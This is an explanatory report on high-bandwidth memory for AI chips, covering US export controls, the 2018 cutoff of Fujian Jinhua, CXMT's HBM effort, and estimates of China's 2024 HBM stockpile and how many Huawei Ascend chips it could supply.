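# US export controls on high-bandwidth memory and China's effort to make its own

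## What high-bandwidth memory is and why AI chips need it

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory made of several memory chips stacked right beside a processor. The processor can read from it many times faster than from ordinary memory. Nearly all leading AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models, use it. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make almost all of the world's supply.

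In December 2024 the US government barred the sale of HBM to China. Chinese firms had stockpiled it before then, and more has entered the country since, some legally inside finished chips and some through smuggling. CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies), China's largest memory maker, and Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, are trying to make their own HBM. The number of AI chips China can build in the next few years depends a good deal on how well those efforts go.

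### From DRAM to a stack

HBM is made from DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the standard working memory of phones, laptops and servers. A DRAM chip stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away in a fraction of a second, so the chip has to keep reading and rewriting its cells, which is why engineers call it dynamic. Manufacturers print the cells on silicon wafers and cut each wafer into small rectangles called dies. In an ordinary computer, the packaged dies sit on a circuit board some distance from the processor, and relatively few wires connect them to it.

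To turn DRAM dies into HBM, a manufacturer etches thousands of holes through each die and fills them with copper to form vertical connections called through-silicon vias (TSVs). It also grinds the dies thin. Those in SK Hynix's first HBM3 were about 30 micrometres thick, thinner than a human hair. It then stacks the dies, usually eight or twelve, and joins each to the next with tiny solder bumps. A base die at the bottom links the memory to the processor. Stacks are called "8-high" or "12-high" after the number of DRAM dies, not counting the base die.

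The finished stack goes next to the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. An interposer underneath connects the two. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, it is usually a piece of silicon that does no computing itself and only carries fine copper wiring. A circuit board cannot carry thousands of wires packed that tightly. Nvidia's Blackwell processor joins two large logic dies to eight HBM stacks in this way.

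Assembly on the interposer is a specialised business. According to Wang, in *Export Controls and HBM*, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC held about 90% of world capacity for the leading method, CoWoS, at the end of 2024. Wang also puts HBM at half the total cost of an Nvidia H100, the accelerator used as a unit in later comparisons. To make AI chips without foreign help, a country needs good DRAM dies and factories that can stack them and package the result. China's capacity for stacking and packaging is a separate constraint.

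### Where the bandwidth comes from

Bandwidth is the amount of data that a memory can deliver each second. For an HBM stack it equals the number of data pins multiplied by the speed of each pin. JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, fixed the speed of HBM3 at up to 6.4 gigabits per second per pin, and an HBM3 stack has 1,024 data pins:

1,024 × 6.4 = 6,554 gigabits per second

Dividing by eight to convert bits to bytes gives about 819 gigabytes per second (GB/s). This bandwidth comes mainly from the width of the interface, since the individual pins are not especially fast. A chip of GDDR, the memory on gaming graphics cards, has only 32 data pins, so it would take 32 such chips to match one stack at equal pin speed. Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4* puts the total for an accelerator with eight 16 GB HBM3 stacks at 128 GB of memory and roughly 6.6 terabytes per second (TB/s)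 of bandwidth.

From HBM2 to HBM3E, each generation raised the pin speed, and some also raised the capacity. HBM4's standard pin speed is slightly lower than HBM3E's, so its extra bandwidth comes from an interface twice as wide. The HBM3 and HBM4 speeds in the table below are JEDEC's, and the HBM3E figures come from an engineering guide by Siemens (2026).

| Generation | Data pins | Speed per pin (gigabits per second) | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Capacity, 8-high | Capacity, 12-high |
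|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 1,024 | 2.0–2.4 | 256–307 | 8 GB | – |
| HBM2E | 1,024 | 3.2–3.6 | 410–461 | 16 GB | 24 GB |
| HBM3 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 | 16 GB | 24 GB |
| HBM3E | 1,024 | 9.2–9.8 | about 1,200 | 24 GB | 36 GB |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 8.0 | 2,048 | 24 GB | 36 GB |

The standards leave room for taller stacks and denser dies. JEDEC, for example, allows HBM4 stacks of up to 16 dies and 64 GB. Some HBM4 products are faster than the standard specifies. Micron (2026) reports pin speeds above 11 gigabits per second and bandwidth above 2.8 TB/s for the HBM4 it began shipping in volume in early 2026. Samsung (2026) advertises up to 3.3 TB/s, but that figure corresponds to its maximum pin speed of 13 gigabits per second. At Samsung's stated consistent speed of 11.7 gigabits per second, bandwidth would be about 3.0 TB/s.

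Two stacks with equal bandwidth can differ in size, so the US rule of December 2024 uses bandwidth per square millimetre as its measure.

### Why generating text strains the memory

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It answers a request in two phases that put very different demands on the hardware.

In the first phase, called prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. Once the chip has fetched a weight (one of the billions of numbers that make up the model) from memory, it can use that weight for every token. With a 2,000-token prompt, the chip uses each fetched weight in 2,000 calculations. Memory can supply weights fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy, so computing power limits the speed of this phase.

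In the second phase, decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before it, so the chip cannot work on them in parallel. It has to read the weights from memory again for every token, and for a single user it uses each weight only once per pass. As a result, the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for data from memory.

Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 140 GB of weights at two bytes per weight, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026). That is too much for one accelerator with eight 16 GB stacks, but two such accelerators could share the model and together read about 13.1 TB/s. Reading all the weights once per token would then take nearly 11 milliseconds, which limits output to about 94 tokens per second for one user. Faster arithmetic units would not raise that limit,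 but doubling the memory bandwidth would double it.

During decode, the chip reads the model's key-value cache as well as its weights. The cache stores intermediate results for every token so far, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the entire conversation at each step. The cache grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3 70B, Patel and Singh calculate that it takes up 1.3 GB at about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB at 128,000.

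Engineers use a formula called the roofline model to tell which limit applies. If a chip can perform P operations per second, its memory delivers B bytes per second, and the task needs I operations for every byte it reads, then the chip's speed cannot exceed the smaller of P and B × I. The two limits are equal when I = P/B. For Nvidia's B300, which Epoch AI lists at 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second and 8 TB/s of bandwidth, that happens near 1,700 operations per byte. In decode for a single user, each 4-bit weight occupies half a byte and requires one multiplication and one addition, or four operations per byte. At that rate the B300 would use about a quarter of one percent of its computing power.

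Operators run such a chip for many users at once. By generating tokens for a batch of several hundred users, the chip can use each weight several hundred times per fetch and come close to the crossover. *SPAD* (2025), a study of separate chips for the two phases, finds that decode shifts towards the computing limit when batches are large, and that prefill shifts towards the memory limit when prompts are very short or very long. But each user has a separate cache, which the chip must read for that user alone, so Patel and Singh conclude that this part of decode stays short of bandwidth at any batch size. All the caches must also fit in memory, so the capacity of the stacks, as well as their speed, determines how many users a chip can serve at once.

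Measurements support the theory. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) found that decode used about 85% of the available HBM bandwidth on a model with 8 billion weights and about 65% on one with 405 billion. For the Qwen3 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, *FengHuang* (2025) reports that decode needs roughly 100 times as much data per operation as prefill.

Software can reduce the amount of memory a model needs. Storing Llama's weights in four bits instead of sixteen cuts them from 140 GB to 35 GB. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced a compressed cache that Patel and Singh say is about a tenth of the usual size. Neither method removes the need for fast memory. Because slow memory hinders prefill less than decode, a designer short of HBM can also put cheaper memory on prefill chips and save the HBM for decode. Epoch AI interprets Huawei's latest products as taking this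 approach.

### Why tall stacks are hard to make

Yield is the share of dies, stacks or packages that work after manufacture. Stacking lowers yield because one bad layer can ruin all the others. Makers test dies before stacking them, but a good die can still crack during handling or bond badly to its neighbour. If each die survives stacking with probability p, and failures are independent, a stack of n dies works with a probability of about pⁿ.

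| Each die survives | 8-high stack works | 12-high stack works |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% |
| 90% | 43% | 28% |

Adding layers lowers yield more for a maker that loses more dies. If a maker loses one die in a hundred, about 92% of its 8-high stacks and 89% of its 12-high stacks work. If it loses one in ten, those shares fall to about 43% and 28%. A failed 12-high stack also wastes more dies, up to twelve. At 95% survival, a factory uses about 12 dies for each working 8-high stack and about 22 for each working 12-high one. For 90% of 12-high stacks to work, more than 99% of dies must survive.

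Actual losses can be lower or higher than this model predicts. Spare connections let a maker repair some faults, but a single process error can spoil many stacks at once. Several good stacks may also be lost later if the accelerator they are attached to fails in final assembly. A maker's wafer count is therefore a poor guide to its HBM output. Even for established firms, HBM takes much more wafer capacity than ordinary DDR5 server memory, roughly three times as much for the same amount of memory, according to Micron.

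### The established makers and the US rules

SK Hynix built the first HBM chip in 2013 with the US processor company AMD, but for years found few buyers. By Wang's account, Samsung dissolved its HBM team in 2019 because the market looked too small. The AI boom then expanded the market. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix took 50% of world HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026). HBM3E still brought in most of the revenue, but HBM4 was growing fast.

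Samsung may already have overtaken SK Hynix in HBM revenue. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reported in October that the brokerage Bernstein estimates third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. Bernstein inferred these figures from regional Korean export statistics, so they are rougher than company accounts.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. It keeps the Entity List, which names organisations that suppliers may not sell controlled goods to without a licence, which BIS usually refuses. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods that companies make abroad with US technology. This is very important for HBM because SK Hynix and Samsung do most of their production in South Korea, and a rule that covered only shipments from the United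 States would barely affect them.

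## The 2018 cutoff of Fujian Jinhua

BIS first used the Entity List against a Chinese memory maker in October 2018, six years before it restricted HBM. The company was Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit, a state-owned firm with a nearly finished DRAM factory in Jinjiang, on China's south-east coast. Foreign engineers left within days. By early 2019 Jinhua was running out of imported materials, and the Taiwanese partner that supplied its technology was pulling out. This is a clear case of an American cutoff stopping a Chinese memory factory, though the factory was unusually easy to stop.

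### A factory with a partner's technology

Jinhua was founded in February 2016. The Chinese government and Fujian province invested $5.6 billion in it, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban*. Its sole purpose was to make DRAM, but it had no DRAM process of its own, so it turned to United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese foundry that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. Design & Reuse reports that under a May 2016 deal, Jinhua would supply equipment and money, UMC would develop the process at its factory in Tainan, and they would own the result jointly. UMC did not plan to go into DRAM production itself.

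By the autumn of 2018, Jinhua had about 1,000 staff and a pilot line making 5,000 usable wafers a month, according to Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018). It planned to make 60,000 a month and was within months of its deadline to start full-scale production.

Micron said that the technology was stolen. US prosecutors later set out the allegation in the Department of Justice's *PRC State-Owned Company, Taiwan Company, And Three Individuals Charged With Economic Espionage* (2018). Stephen Chen, the president of a Micron subsidiary in Taiwan, resigned in July 2015 and joined UMC, where he helped negotiate the Jinhua deal and then ran the DRAM project. He recruited former colleagues from Micron, including J.T. Ho and Kenny Wang. Prosecutors alleged that Wang downloaded more than 900 confidential files before leaving Micron. Chen later became president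 of Jinhua.

Micron sued UMC in Taiwan in February 2017, according to *Micron and UMC announced global settlement of trade secret theft dispute* (2021), a note on the case by the Taiwanese law firm TIPLO. That December, Micron sued UMC and Jinhua in California. UMC responded with a patent suit against Micron in China. UMC's co-president also defended the company's expertise, telling investors that it had made DRAM from 1996 to 2010, as Lisa Wang reported in *UMC posts first loss in decade* (2019). But UMC had stopped making DRAM about six years before the Jinhua project began, and DRAM processes had advanced several generations in that time.

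### The listing and the indictment

The listing took effect on 30 October 2018. The US Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd (Jinhua)* (2018) gives a mainly economic reason: Jinhua was close to completing a large amount of DRAM capacity, probably with technology of US origin, and the extra output "threatens the long term economic viability of U.S. suppliers" of parts for American military systems. Micron was the only US company making DRAM. The fear was that cheap Chinese chips would drive it out of business and leave the US military dependent on China. Douglas Jacobson, a trade lawyer in Washington, called this use of the Entity List unprecedented, according to DW's *US bans sales to Fujian Jinhua*.

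The terms were about as strict as the list allows. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of an Entity to the Entity List* (2018) required a licence for every item subject to US export regulations, with none of the usual exceptions. Only shipments already on their way that day could still go through. A committee drawn from several departments adds companies to the list by majority vote. It needs reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that a company poses a significant risk to US interests, but it does not have to prove that the company has broken the law.

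Two days later the Department of Justice unsealed an indictment that a grand jury had returned in September. It charged UMC, Jinhua, Chen, Ho and Kenny Wang with conspiring to commit economic espionage, conspiring to steal trade secrets, and receiving stolen secrets. The department also filed a civil suit to keep DRAM made with the disputed technology out of the United States. The courts took more than five years to resolve the charges, but Jinhua lost its suppliers immediately.

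### How the cutoff stopped the factory

Staff from Applied Materials, one of the largest makers of chip equipment, left Jinhua on the day of the announcement, Bloomberg reported. Two other American toolmakers, Lam Research and KLA-Tencor (now KLA), also recalled their engineers. The three companies had supplied most of Jinhua's equipment. ASML, the Dutch maker of the lithography machines that print circuit patterns, pulled out within days and abandoned work on a second production line. Its machines contain American parts, which may explain why a US rule affected it. ASML declined to comment on individual customers.

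A DRAM wafer goes through hundreds of steps, in which machines deposit thin films, print patterns on them, etch them, clean the surface and measure the result. If one kind of machine is missing or broken, no wafer gets finished, so losing even a few suppliers can stop a chip factory.

A new factory is even more vulnerable. Jinhua had about a twelfth of its planned capacity, so it needed many more machines. A delivered machine also needs the supplier's engineers to install and calibrate it, and then to help the customer find settings that produce good wafers. Engineers from ASML and KLA-Tencor had been on Jinhua's factory floor, advising its staff on how to use their equipment. The listing required licences for technology as well as goods, so an American engineer could have needed one to explain how to tune a machine.

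Machines already in service need support too. Plasma wears away the insides of etching chambers, pumps and valves fail, and measuring instruments drift out of adjustment. Unlike an established factory, a start-up has had little time to build up a stock of spare parts or a staff of technicians who know each machine's faults. Production also uses up chemicals, gases and other materials, some of which Jinhua imported.

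These shortages stopped Jinhua's expansion within days, but the pilot line lasted longer. In late November Jinhua still intended to keep producing, and trucks were still delivering chemicals for testing. Early in 2019 Silicon UK, citing the Financial Times, reported that production would halt by March, about four months after the listing, as imported materials ran out.

UMC's departure makes it harder to say how much of this the equipment ban caused. UMC suspended its research for Jinhua on 31 October, a move the Taipei Times (2018) described as temporary. Clarke reports in *UMC backs away from China DRAM venture* that by January UMC was moving about 140 of its 300 engineers off the project, and the Financial Times soon reported that more than 200 were back in Taiwan. Even with a full store of spare parts, Jinhua would have had an unfinished process and few people able to complete it. UMC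 left because of the US action, but a company that had developed its own process would not have been exposed to losing a partner this way.

Jinhua looked for replacement equipment in Japan, South Korea and elsewhere. NAURA, a toolmaker in Beijing, kept shipping to Jinhua after the ban but could not equip the whole line, and no Chinese company could replace ASML's lithography machines. Earlier in 2018, the US had lifted a similar ban on ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, after Xi Jinping appealed to Donald Trump. Jinhua's managers hoped for the same kind of political rescue but did not get one.

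The cutoff also cost American companies sales. Applied Materials had expected "meaningful" sales to Jinhua, and partly blamed the loss of that business for its weak forecast that November.

### Guilty plea, settlements and acquittal

UMC was the first defendant to settle with the US government. In October 2020 it pleaded guilty to one charge of receiving a stolen trade secret and accepted a $60 million fine (UMC, 2020). Prosecutors dropped the other charges against it, including conspiracy to commit economic espionage, and UMC agreed to help them prosecute Jinhua.

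The US Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case* lists the facts UMC admitted. UMC's IT department found Micron material on Ho's computer. Chen then approved two laptops that stayed off the company network, which let employees use the files without IT noticing. Kenny Wang used one Micron file to adjust UMC's design rules, the limits on the size and spacing of features on a chip. When Taiwanese authorities searched the offices, Wang and Ho asked a colleague to hide papers, USB drives and a laptop. Chen became president of Jinhua the same month.

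Micron settled with UMC in November 2021 for an undisclosed sum, UMC (2021) announced. It settled with Jinhua in December 2023. It had a commercial reason to do so, because the Chinese government had barred Micron's chips from critical infrastructure that May. Bloomberg Law's *Micron Settles IP Theft Lawsuit Amid Push to Repair Beijing Ties* (2023) links the settlement to Micron's efforts to mend relations with Beijing. Micron's decision to drop its case is therefore weak evidence about the merits of its claims.

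Judge Maxine Chesney tried Jinhua on the criminal charges in San Francisco without a jury and found the company not guilty on 27 February 2024, according to Reuters' *Chinese firm Fujian Jinhua cleared of US allegations* (2024). Her one-page order did not discuss her reasons, according to Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024). The South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges* reports that she ruled prosecutors had failed to prove that Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data.

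The acquittal is compatible with UMC's guilty plea. UMC admitted what its own employees had done with Micron's files, but prosecutors still had to prove Jinhua's part in it beyond reasonable doubt. The verdict had no direct effect on the listing, which BIS had based on a risk to American suppliers. The committee can add a company to the Entity List by a simple majority but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. By the time of the verdict, Jinhua's project with UMC had been over for about five years.

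### Jinhua since the cutoff

In November 2022 Nikkei Asia reported that Huawei engineers had arrived to help restart the factory, according to Lu in *Blacklisted Chinese DRAM maker reportedly producing for Huawei*. The reported plan was to refit the plant to make logic chips for Huawei, which had been on the Entity List since 2019. In August 2023 a BIS spokesperson said it was "no surprise" that Huawei, Jinhua and others had sought state support, as quoted in Fox Business' *Huawei building secret chip network to dodge US sanctions*.

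Jinhua has since returned to memory chips on a small scale. KrASIA's *China makes inroads in DRAM chips in challenge to Samsung and Micron*, a republished Nikkei report, describes Jinhua making small batches of lower-grade DRAM with Huawei's help. The market researcher TrendForce says these chips are for consumer electronics. Liu's *Chinese memory module makers ramp up production* reports that in May 2026 the industry still widely regarded CXMT as the only Chinese DRAM maker to have reached mass production.

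Epoch AI nonetheless names Jinhua (JHICC) among several smaller Chinese companies likely to have meaningful HBM capacity by about 2030. Jinhua's small batches of lower-grade DRAM give this forecast little support so far. Huawei's backing is a better reason to take it seriously, because Huawei needs HBM and Jinhua has a factory building and some experience making DRAM. Jinhua had once been months away from starting to produce 60,000 wafers a month, but more than seven years after the listing it was nowhere near that output.

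### Whether a listing would stop CXMT

Jinhua is an obvious precedent in the dispute over whether to put CXMT on the Entity List. In November 2018 analysts at Samsung Securities wrote that most market watchers expected both Jinhua and Hefei Changxin, now CXMT, to be forced out of the market. BIS listed only Jinhua, so CXMT kept its access to American tools, and it became the world's fourth-largest DRAM supplier. The contrast suggests that a listing can badly damage a start-up, although CXMT also had the advantage of not relying on UMC.

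CXMT is far larger than Jinhua was. According to TrendForce's *CXMT Reportedly Eyes Second Beijing 12-inch DRAM Fab* (2026), its three factories can process about 300,000 wafers a month. That is 60 times the output of Jinhua's pilot line. *Chinese memory chipmaker narrows gap to global top three* (Zhang, 2026) reports that CXMT's share of the world DRAM market reached 10% in the second quarter of 2026. A company of this size has engineers who know its machines and income to pay for replacements, and it can strip some machines for parts to keep others running. A cutoff would therefore probably reduce its output gradually, whereas Jinhua's stopped within months.

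The experience of YMTC, China's main maker of NAND flash (the memory that stores files on phones and laptops), supports this view. In October 2022 Applied Materials, KLA and Lam began withdrawing staff from YMTC after new US rules, according to Transport Topics' *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory*. BIS added the company to the Entity List that December. But YMTC, already an established producer, survived. In the second quarter of 2026 it had 14% of world NAND shipments, behind only Samsung and SK Hynix, according to China Daily's *Memory chipmaker passes IPO coaching review* (2026). DRAM may be harder to sustain under a cutoff because it relies more on fine lithography, where Chinese toolmakers are weakest. NAND makers add capacity largely by building more layers, which depends on etching and deposition.

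CXMT also has more domestic equipment to choose from than Jinhua had, but that equipment cannot fully replace foreign tools. *CXMT sees tight DRAM supply through 2H26, accelerates server memory* (Li, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company was speeding up its validation of Chinese-made tools. Validation means running trial wafers to check that a new machine performs well enough for production. A company still validating replacements is not ready to do without its foreign suppliers, and Tom's Hardware reported in August that limited access to advanced tools was holding back CXMT's expansion plans.

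In HBM, CXMT's position is closer to Jinhua's in 2018. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume production by late November 2026. CXMT can make the dies on its existing DRAM lines, but it also needs equipment to etch TSVs, thin the dies and stack them, and it has far less experience with those steps. If that equipment has to come from abroad, a cutoff could set back CXMT's HBM much more than its ordinary DRAM.

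## Chinese stockpiling before the controls, 2024

Chinese firms had months of warning before the US ban on HBM sales, whereas Jinhua had lost its American suppliers on the day BIS announced its listing. News of the ban leaked months before BIS published the rule on 2 December 2024, and sellers then had until 31 December to comply. By the most widely used estimate, Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of HBM before that deadline. Most probably went to Huawei, which used much of the memory in its 2025 accelerators.

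### Months of warning

CXMT reportedly began buying tools for HBM production in February 2024, shortly after American commentators suggested such tools as a logical next target for export controls, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. *China AI Chip Development Completely Blocked*, in The Asia Business Daily, cites a June Bloomberg report that Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, would ask the Netherlands and Japan to block sales of HBM-making equipment to China.

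A possible ban on the memory itself became public at the end of July. Air Freight News' *US weighs restrictions on China’s access to AI memory chips*, a republished Bloomberg report, said the US was considering barring Micron, SK Hynix and Samsung from supplying Chinese firms with HBM2 or anything newer. It named the foreign direct product rule as a possible legal basis and late August as the earliest likely date. In September, Estevez said at a Washington conference that South Korea's HBM should serve the needs of the United States and its allies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Urges South Korea to Develop HBM for US Alliance*.

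Dawn's *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (2024), a Reuters report from 6 August, cites three unnamed sources who said that Huawei, Baidu and others had been buying more high-bandwidth memory since early in the year. Tencent, a chip start-up called Haawking and satellite manufacturers were also buying. The buyers mostly wanted HBM2E, then two generations behind the best available, and one source said Huawei was already using Samsung's HBM2E in its Ascend chips.

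Samsung was the obvious seller because Micron had stopped selling HBM to China in 2023 and SK Hynix had sold out its 2024 production. Samsung also had more reason to look for customers in China because it was having trouble qualifying its most advanced HBM for Nvidia's accelerators.

Estimates of how much Samsung depended on those customers vary. One of the Reuters sources put China at about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024. Wang gives 20% for the year, but was writing in early December, too soon to count a year-end rush of orders. Chiang and Chen report that South Korea's trade ministry called the share small, but the ministry was trying to reassure the industry at the time.

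### The estimate of 13 million stacks

The figure of 13 million stacks comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, which published it in April 2025 in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025). That September, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reported that 11.4 million of the stacks came directly from Samsung and the rest from other suppliers and by other routes. According to the same report, Samsung shipped 7 million of its stacks in the month between the rule's publication and the compliance deadline.

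SemiAnalysis cites no customs records or company accounts for these totals, and its December figure is surprisingly high. Seven million 8-high stacks contain 56 million DRAM dies, so Samsung would probably have had to draw on inventory to ship that many in a month. The same article describes Samsung exporting as much as it could throughout the quarter, so the rush may have lasted longer than a month.

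Later accounts mostly repeat the estimate. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) divides the 13 million stacks into 6 million before the announcement and 7 million after it, and values the 7 million at over $1 billion. It attributes all 13 million to Samsung, whereas SemiAnalysis attributes 11.4 million to the company. Epoch AI also starts from 13 million and assumes each stack holds 16 GB.

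*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published by CSIS in early 2025, cites industry sources who said Huawei had enough HBM for at least a year of planned production, mostly from Samsung and possibly bought through shell companies. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to ship 653,000 Ascend 910Cs, its leading chip at the time, in 2025. Making that many would take about 6.5 million stacks if one package in five failed. A stockpile of many millions of stacks is therefore plausible, but the CSIS account is too imprecise to show whether it was closer to 8 million or 13 million.

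### Foreign parts inside the 910C

Physical evidence shows that Korean memory reached Huawei's chips. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to identify their components, found in 2024 that TSMC had made a Huawei Ascend 910B, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024). US rules had barred TSMC from making Huawei's chips since 2020. Patel, Nishball and Xie report that Huawei got around the rules by buying about $500 million of wafers through another company, Sophgo.

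TechInsights (2025) completed its first analyses of the 910C the following August. It found TSMC dies and components from Samsung and SK Hynix in several samples, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Mezha's *Huawei uses TSMC and Samsung components in its chip production despite restrictions* identifies the memory as HBM2E. This fits Epoch AI's figures, which imply about 3.2 TB/s of bandwidth for the 910C, or 400 GB/s for each of eight stacks, close to the lower end of the HBM2E range.

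A teardown can identify the maker and generation of a component, but usually not when the buyer acquired it or from whom. Some HBM2E reached China after the ban, so these samples do not prove that the memory came from the 2024 stockpile. They are also too few to show what share of all 910Cs used foreign parts. The evidence on the logic dies is broader, since Patel and colleagues say that every 910B and 910C obtained by TechInsights, the US government and others had TSMC dies.

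How Huawei got the memory is less clear. Samsung and SK Hynix say they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls, according to *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*, from the news aggregator Particle.news. SemiAnalysis says that Samsung sold to other Chinese customers, which passed the stacks on to Huawei. Most Chinese firms could legally buy HBM before December 2024, but Huawei was already on the Entity List, so resale to it may have broken US rules even when Samsung's original sale did not. CSIS, however, describes Huawei's stockpiling as legal.

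### How many chips the stockpile could make

A 910C has 128 GB of memory, which takes eight 16 GB stacks. Thirteen million stacks would therefore be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, the number SemiAnalysis gives, if none were lost in failed packages. At the 80% packaging yield Epoch AI assumes, the stockpile would be enough for 1.3 million working chips. CSIS's industry sources put the yield at roughly 75%, which would give 1.2 million.

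The supply of logic dies offers a rough check on the total. Patel and colleagues estimate that TSMC made 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei, enough for 800,000 910Bs, which use one die each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, which use two. A 910B has 64 GB of memory, or four stacks. At four stacks per die, Huawei would have wanted 11.6 million stacks if it planned to use all the dies, which is about the size of the stockpile SemiAnalysis reports.

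To estimate how much of the stockpile was left at the start of 2026, Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the stacks went to Huawei and that Huawei had by then used them to make 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs.

| Step | Millions of stacks |
|---|---|
| Total stockpile | 13.0 |
| Huawei's 80% share | 10.4 |
| Used for 300,000 working 910Bs | −1.5 |
| Used for 610,000 working 910Cs | −6.1 |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 |

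The two deductions include the stacks lost in failed packages. The remaining 2.8 million stacks could fill 350,000 packages, of which 280,000 would work.

This result is much less certain than it looks because it is a small difference between two large numbers. If the stockpile was 10% smaller than SemiAnalysis estimates, the number of further chips falls by 37%. The table below shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, with any change in yield applied to both past and future production.

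| Changed assumption | Further 910Cs possible |
|---|---|
| None | 280,000 |
| Stockpile of 10 million stacks | 40,000 |
| Stockpile of 11.4 million stacks | 150,000 |
| Huawei's share is 70% | 150,000 |
| Huawei's share is 90% | 410,000 |
| Packaging yield is 75% | 215,000 |
| Packaging yield is 90% | 410,000 |
| Huawei had already made 653,000 910Cs | 240,000 |

With a stockpile of 10 million stacks and a yield of 75%, Huawei would have run out before the end of 2025.

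There is also some doubt about what the 13 million includes. SemiAnalysis describes it as the number of stacks China procured, which is not the same as the number it held on a given date. Epoch AI deducts only the chips that Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025. But Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and their 2025 figures imply about 152,000 more 910Bs. If the 13 million stacks had to supply all of those chips and the 653,000 910Cs, there would be enough memory left for only about 58,000 more, even if every chip shipped in 2024 was a 910B.

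Epoch AI raises its own figure to 430,000 Ascends by assuming that smuggled memory replaced part of the stockpile in 2025. That is still less than a third of the 1.5 million that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

Huawei cannot easily use the leftover stacks in its newer chips. The smaller version of the Ascend 950DT has room for four 24 GB stacks and needs 4 TB/s of bandwidth, but four HBM2E stacks would supply at most about 1.8 TB/s. Epoch AI therefore assigns the rest of the stockpile to the 910C and expects Huawei to use it up in 2026. SemiAnalysis had predicted in September 2025 that China would run short of foreign HBM by the end of that year. Either date is plausible because the calculation is sensitive to its inputs.

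### The case for giving notice, and its cost

CSIS considers the delay one of the greatest weaknesses of American export controls. The US and its allies have updated their rules about once a year, while Chinese companies make large purchases at short notice. Huawei built up a multiyear stock of American chips before tighter rules took effect in 2020. *The H20 Problem*, by IFP, another Washington think tank, also says a leak nearly six months before the rule allowed Huawei to collect a year's supply of HBM.

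The US government had a reason to take its time, because the December package also restricted chipmaking equipment, much of which China could have bought from other countries. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said she had to make sure China could not get the same goods from Japan, Korea or Europe. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) reports that Japan and the Netherlands were expected to issue their own controls in exchange for exemptions from parts of the American ones. Moving before allies are ready can also cause stockpiling. SemiAnalysis says that allied controls often follow American ones six months later or not at all, and that Chinese firms use the gap to order years' worth of Japanese and Dutch tools.

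This argument is weaker for memory. None of the three main HBM makers is Japanese or Dutch, and the foreign direct product rule gave the US a way to restrict the two Korean ones. The US still had reasons to consult South Korea. The ban would cost Korean companies sales, and Mobile World Live's *US talks up need for HBM chip curbs on China* reports that South Korea's trade minister, Cheong In-kyo, had voiced concern about it. American officials also need Korean help to detect resale. But BIS could probably have banned HBM sales first and kept negotiating over equipment. The main objection is that an early memory ban would have warned Chinese firms to buy equipment, though CXMT was reportedly already doing so.

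BIS had already published the rule before the final month, so negotiation with allies does not explain that month. A compliance period gives exporters time to work out which products a rule covers and what to do about signed contracts. CSIS accepts that stockpiling limits the damage to sellers. But BIS has not always allowed such a period. It gave Jinhua's suppliers none, and its slides on the December 2024 rules show no delay for most of the companies it added to the Entity List at the same time.

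If SemiAnalysis's count of 7 million stacks is right, Huawei could make 560,000 910Cs from that month's purchases, assuming an 80% share of the stacks and an 80% packaging yield. That is nearly as many as Epoch AI thinks it had made by the end of 2025. An immediate ban would not necessarily have prevented all of those purchases, since buyers who expected one would have ordered earlier. AI Frontiers acknowledges that faster rules may mean less support from allies, but argues that speed should come first. For HBM, BIS could have gained several weeks by dropping the compliance period, with little diplomatic harm.

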